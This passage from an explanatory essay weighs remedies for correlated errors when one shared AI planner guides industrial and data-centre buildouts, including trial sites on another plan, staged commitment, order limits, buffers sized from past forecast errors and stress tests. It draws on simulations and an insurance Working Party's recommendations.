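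Kohli also tested which measurements a regulator could use as a warning. Across 80 simulated economies, an index based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in later market-wide selling, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. An industrial regulator might similarly learn more from firms' total orders than from the number of planning vendors.

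Firms may not want to reveal their orders. In Kohli's proposal, the regulator would receive only an encrypted total with random noise added, which hides any one client's trades. The noise hardly affects the total for 100,000 clients, but for twenty transformer makers, noise large enough to hide one firm's orders would make the total much less useful. A trusted third party, which the Working Party recommends for monitoring insurers, would probably suit a small industry better.

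### Trying another plan on purpose

Random choices would reduce output less if the planner limited them to options it rated nearly equal. Suppose it has 40 plants to build and gives four of them a process that it predicts will produce 3% less than its preferred process. If the prediction is correct, the industry loses 0.3% of its output. If the alternative instead produces 5% more, every later plant can use it.

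Computer scientists also have rules for choosing what to try. One ranks each option by the best result it could plausibly give instead of by its average result, so it favours options that nobody knows much about. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would accept such a rule, because they would bear the losses while later users gained most of the benefit. A shared planner could divide those losses among all the firms, which gives it an advantage over separate planners that rarely experiment.

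A trial site follows another planner's design, ratios and buffers. No published study seems to have tested this in an industrial buildout, so the case for it rests on reasoning and simulations. If 36 of 40 plants shared a faulty design, four trial plants with a different design could keep running, as long as they didn't use the same faulty part. They could also show whether a low yield came from the main planner's chosen method or from a problem that affects every method. Trial sites require extra engineering and reduce the savings from repeating one design.

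Trial sites can't show that the planner's forecast of total demand is wrong, because they sell to the same customers as the other plants. And if a flaw appears only after three years of wear, a trial won't make it show up any sooner in the main plants. In that case, the trial is useful mainly because it gives the industry a working design to switch to.

### Committing in stages

Instead of ordering 100 data centres at once, the planner could order 70 and pay suppliers to reserve capacity for the other 30. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 70 or 100, and the reservation costs 10% of the price of the extra 30. Building all 100 now wastes the price of 15 data centres on average. The reservation costs the price of three, plus any loss from opening the last 30 late if demand is 100. Reserving is cheaper on average if each late opening costs less than 80% of a data centre's price.

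If the chance of weak demand is only 10%, building everything now wastes the price of three data centres on average, so the reservation can't save money. The decision depends on how likely the forecast is to be wrong. An overconfident planner will underestimate that chance and build too early, so somebody else should set the rule for when to build. For example, each new round could begin only when outside customers have leased a certain share of the previous one.

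Leases are useful only if customers sign them early enough. If building takes four years and customers don't sign until a site opens, a company that builds in stages must either pause for a long time or commit to the next stage without signed leases. As with trial sites, there seems to be no evidence from real buildouts.

Order limits are simpler to apply, and a spending limit made the agents in the Beer Game steadier. But a tight limit can interfere with ordinary business. In Kohli's simulation, the tightest cap on trading took effect on 54% of days. When Kohli combined a looser cap with spread trades and different risk settings, the cap took effect on only 0.7% of days. A limit is therefore less disruptive when other rules prevent most surges.

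A limit can catch a wrong target only if it comes from a source other than the planner's forecast. One option is to compare the plan with the world's expected output of chips, as London Economics International did with forecasts of data-centre power. But when demand really is growing fast, a limit delays capacity that customers need.

### Buffers and stress tests that don't trust the model

A separate method could size buffers from the record of past forecast errors instead of the planner's own estimate. In the earlier example of an overconfident planner, this would double each stage's buffer, from about 8% to 16%, and reduce the risk of a shortage to the level the planner had calculated. Each stage would pay for the extra stock or capacity. If the target is also too high, the larger buffers would increase the surplus.

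In the simulated insurance industry, a full safety margin prevented more large failures than using four models instead of one, which is the best support for separate buffers. A new industry would have few past errors to learn from, so it might have to use records from similar construction projects.

For insurance, the Working Party recommends an industry-wide exercise to work out what would happen if a major model had a major flaw. The exercise would also help measure how much the variety of models protects insurers. The Working Party recommends that firms use scenarios that don't depend on a model. Even if a model gives a disaster a very low probability, a simple count of the insured buildings in one area still shows how much the insurer would lose if the model were wrong.

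In a reverse stress test, a firm looks for the least extreme event that would ruin it. Suppose a data-centre builder can't repay its loans if customers rent 15% less space than the planner forecast. If forecast errors follow a normal curve, the chance of this is about 1 in 740 with a standard deviation of 5%, and about 1 in 15 with a standard deviation of 10%. The builder can see that it should borrow less or find a tenant in advance, even if it doesn't know which figure is right.

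The Working Party also suggests that insurers could train for the failure of a model, as pilots practise landing by hand in case their equipment fails. It advises firms to treat near misses as warnings rather than as proof that their safeguards work. It recommends checking some decisions at random, because people tend to look for errors only when a result surprises them. Random checks would be particularly useful with a shared planner, since its plans match each other and so look normal.

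Regulators can help by accepting estimates that differ from the standard model's if the firm can justify them. The Working Party also designed a scorecard of ten risk factors, including the variety of models and the frequency of random checks. It advises against using the score for regulation, because firms would learn to improve their scores without reducing the risk. These recommendations are expert opinion, and the white paper doesn't measure their costs or effects.

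### Which remedy catches which error?

A remedy can help by revealing an error or by limiting the damage. The table rates the remedies against the planner's four kinds of error. These ratings are inferences from the evidence above, not test results.

| Remedy | Wrong target | Wrong ratio | Faulty design | Buffers too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several models | Partly | Partly | If each makes its own design | Partly |
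| Ensemble with separate forecasts published | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Randomised choices | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Trial sites on another plan | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Staged commitment | If outside demand is visible in time | Yes | If the flaw appears early | No |
| Order limits | If they come from separate data | No | No | No |
| Buffers set by a separate method | No | For a time | No | Yes |
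| Stress tests | Show the damage | Show the damage | Show the damage | Yes |

A wrong target is the hardest error to catch, because firms have to look for evidence outside the plan. Several models may all forecast demand for 100 data centres, and trial sites can't show whether that total is right. The most useful evidence is probably the number of outside customers who have signed leases, which also costs little to collect. Someone must have the authority to stop the next round of construction if that number is too low, even when the planner still recommends going ahead.
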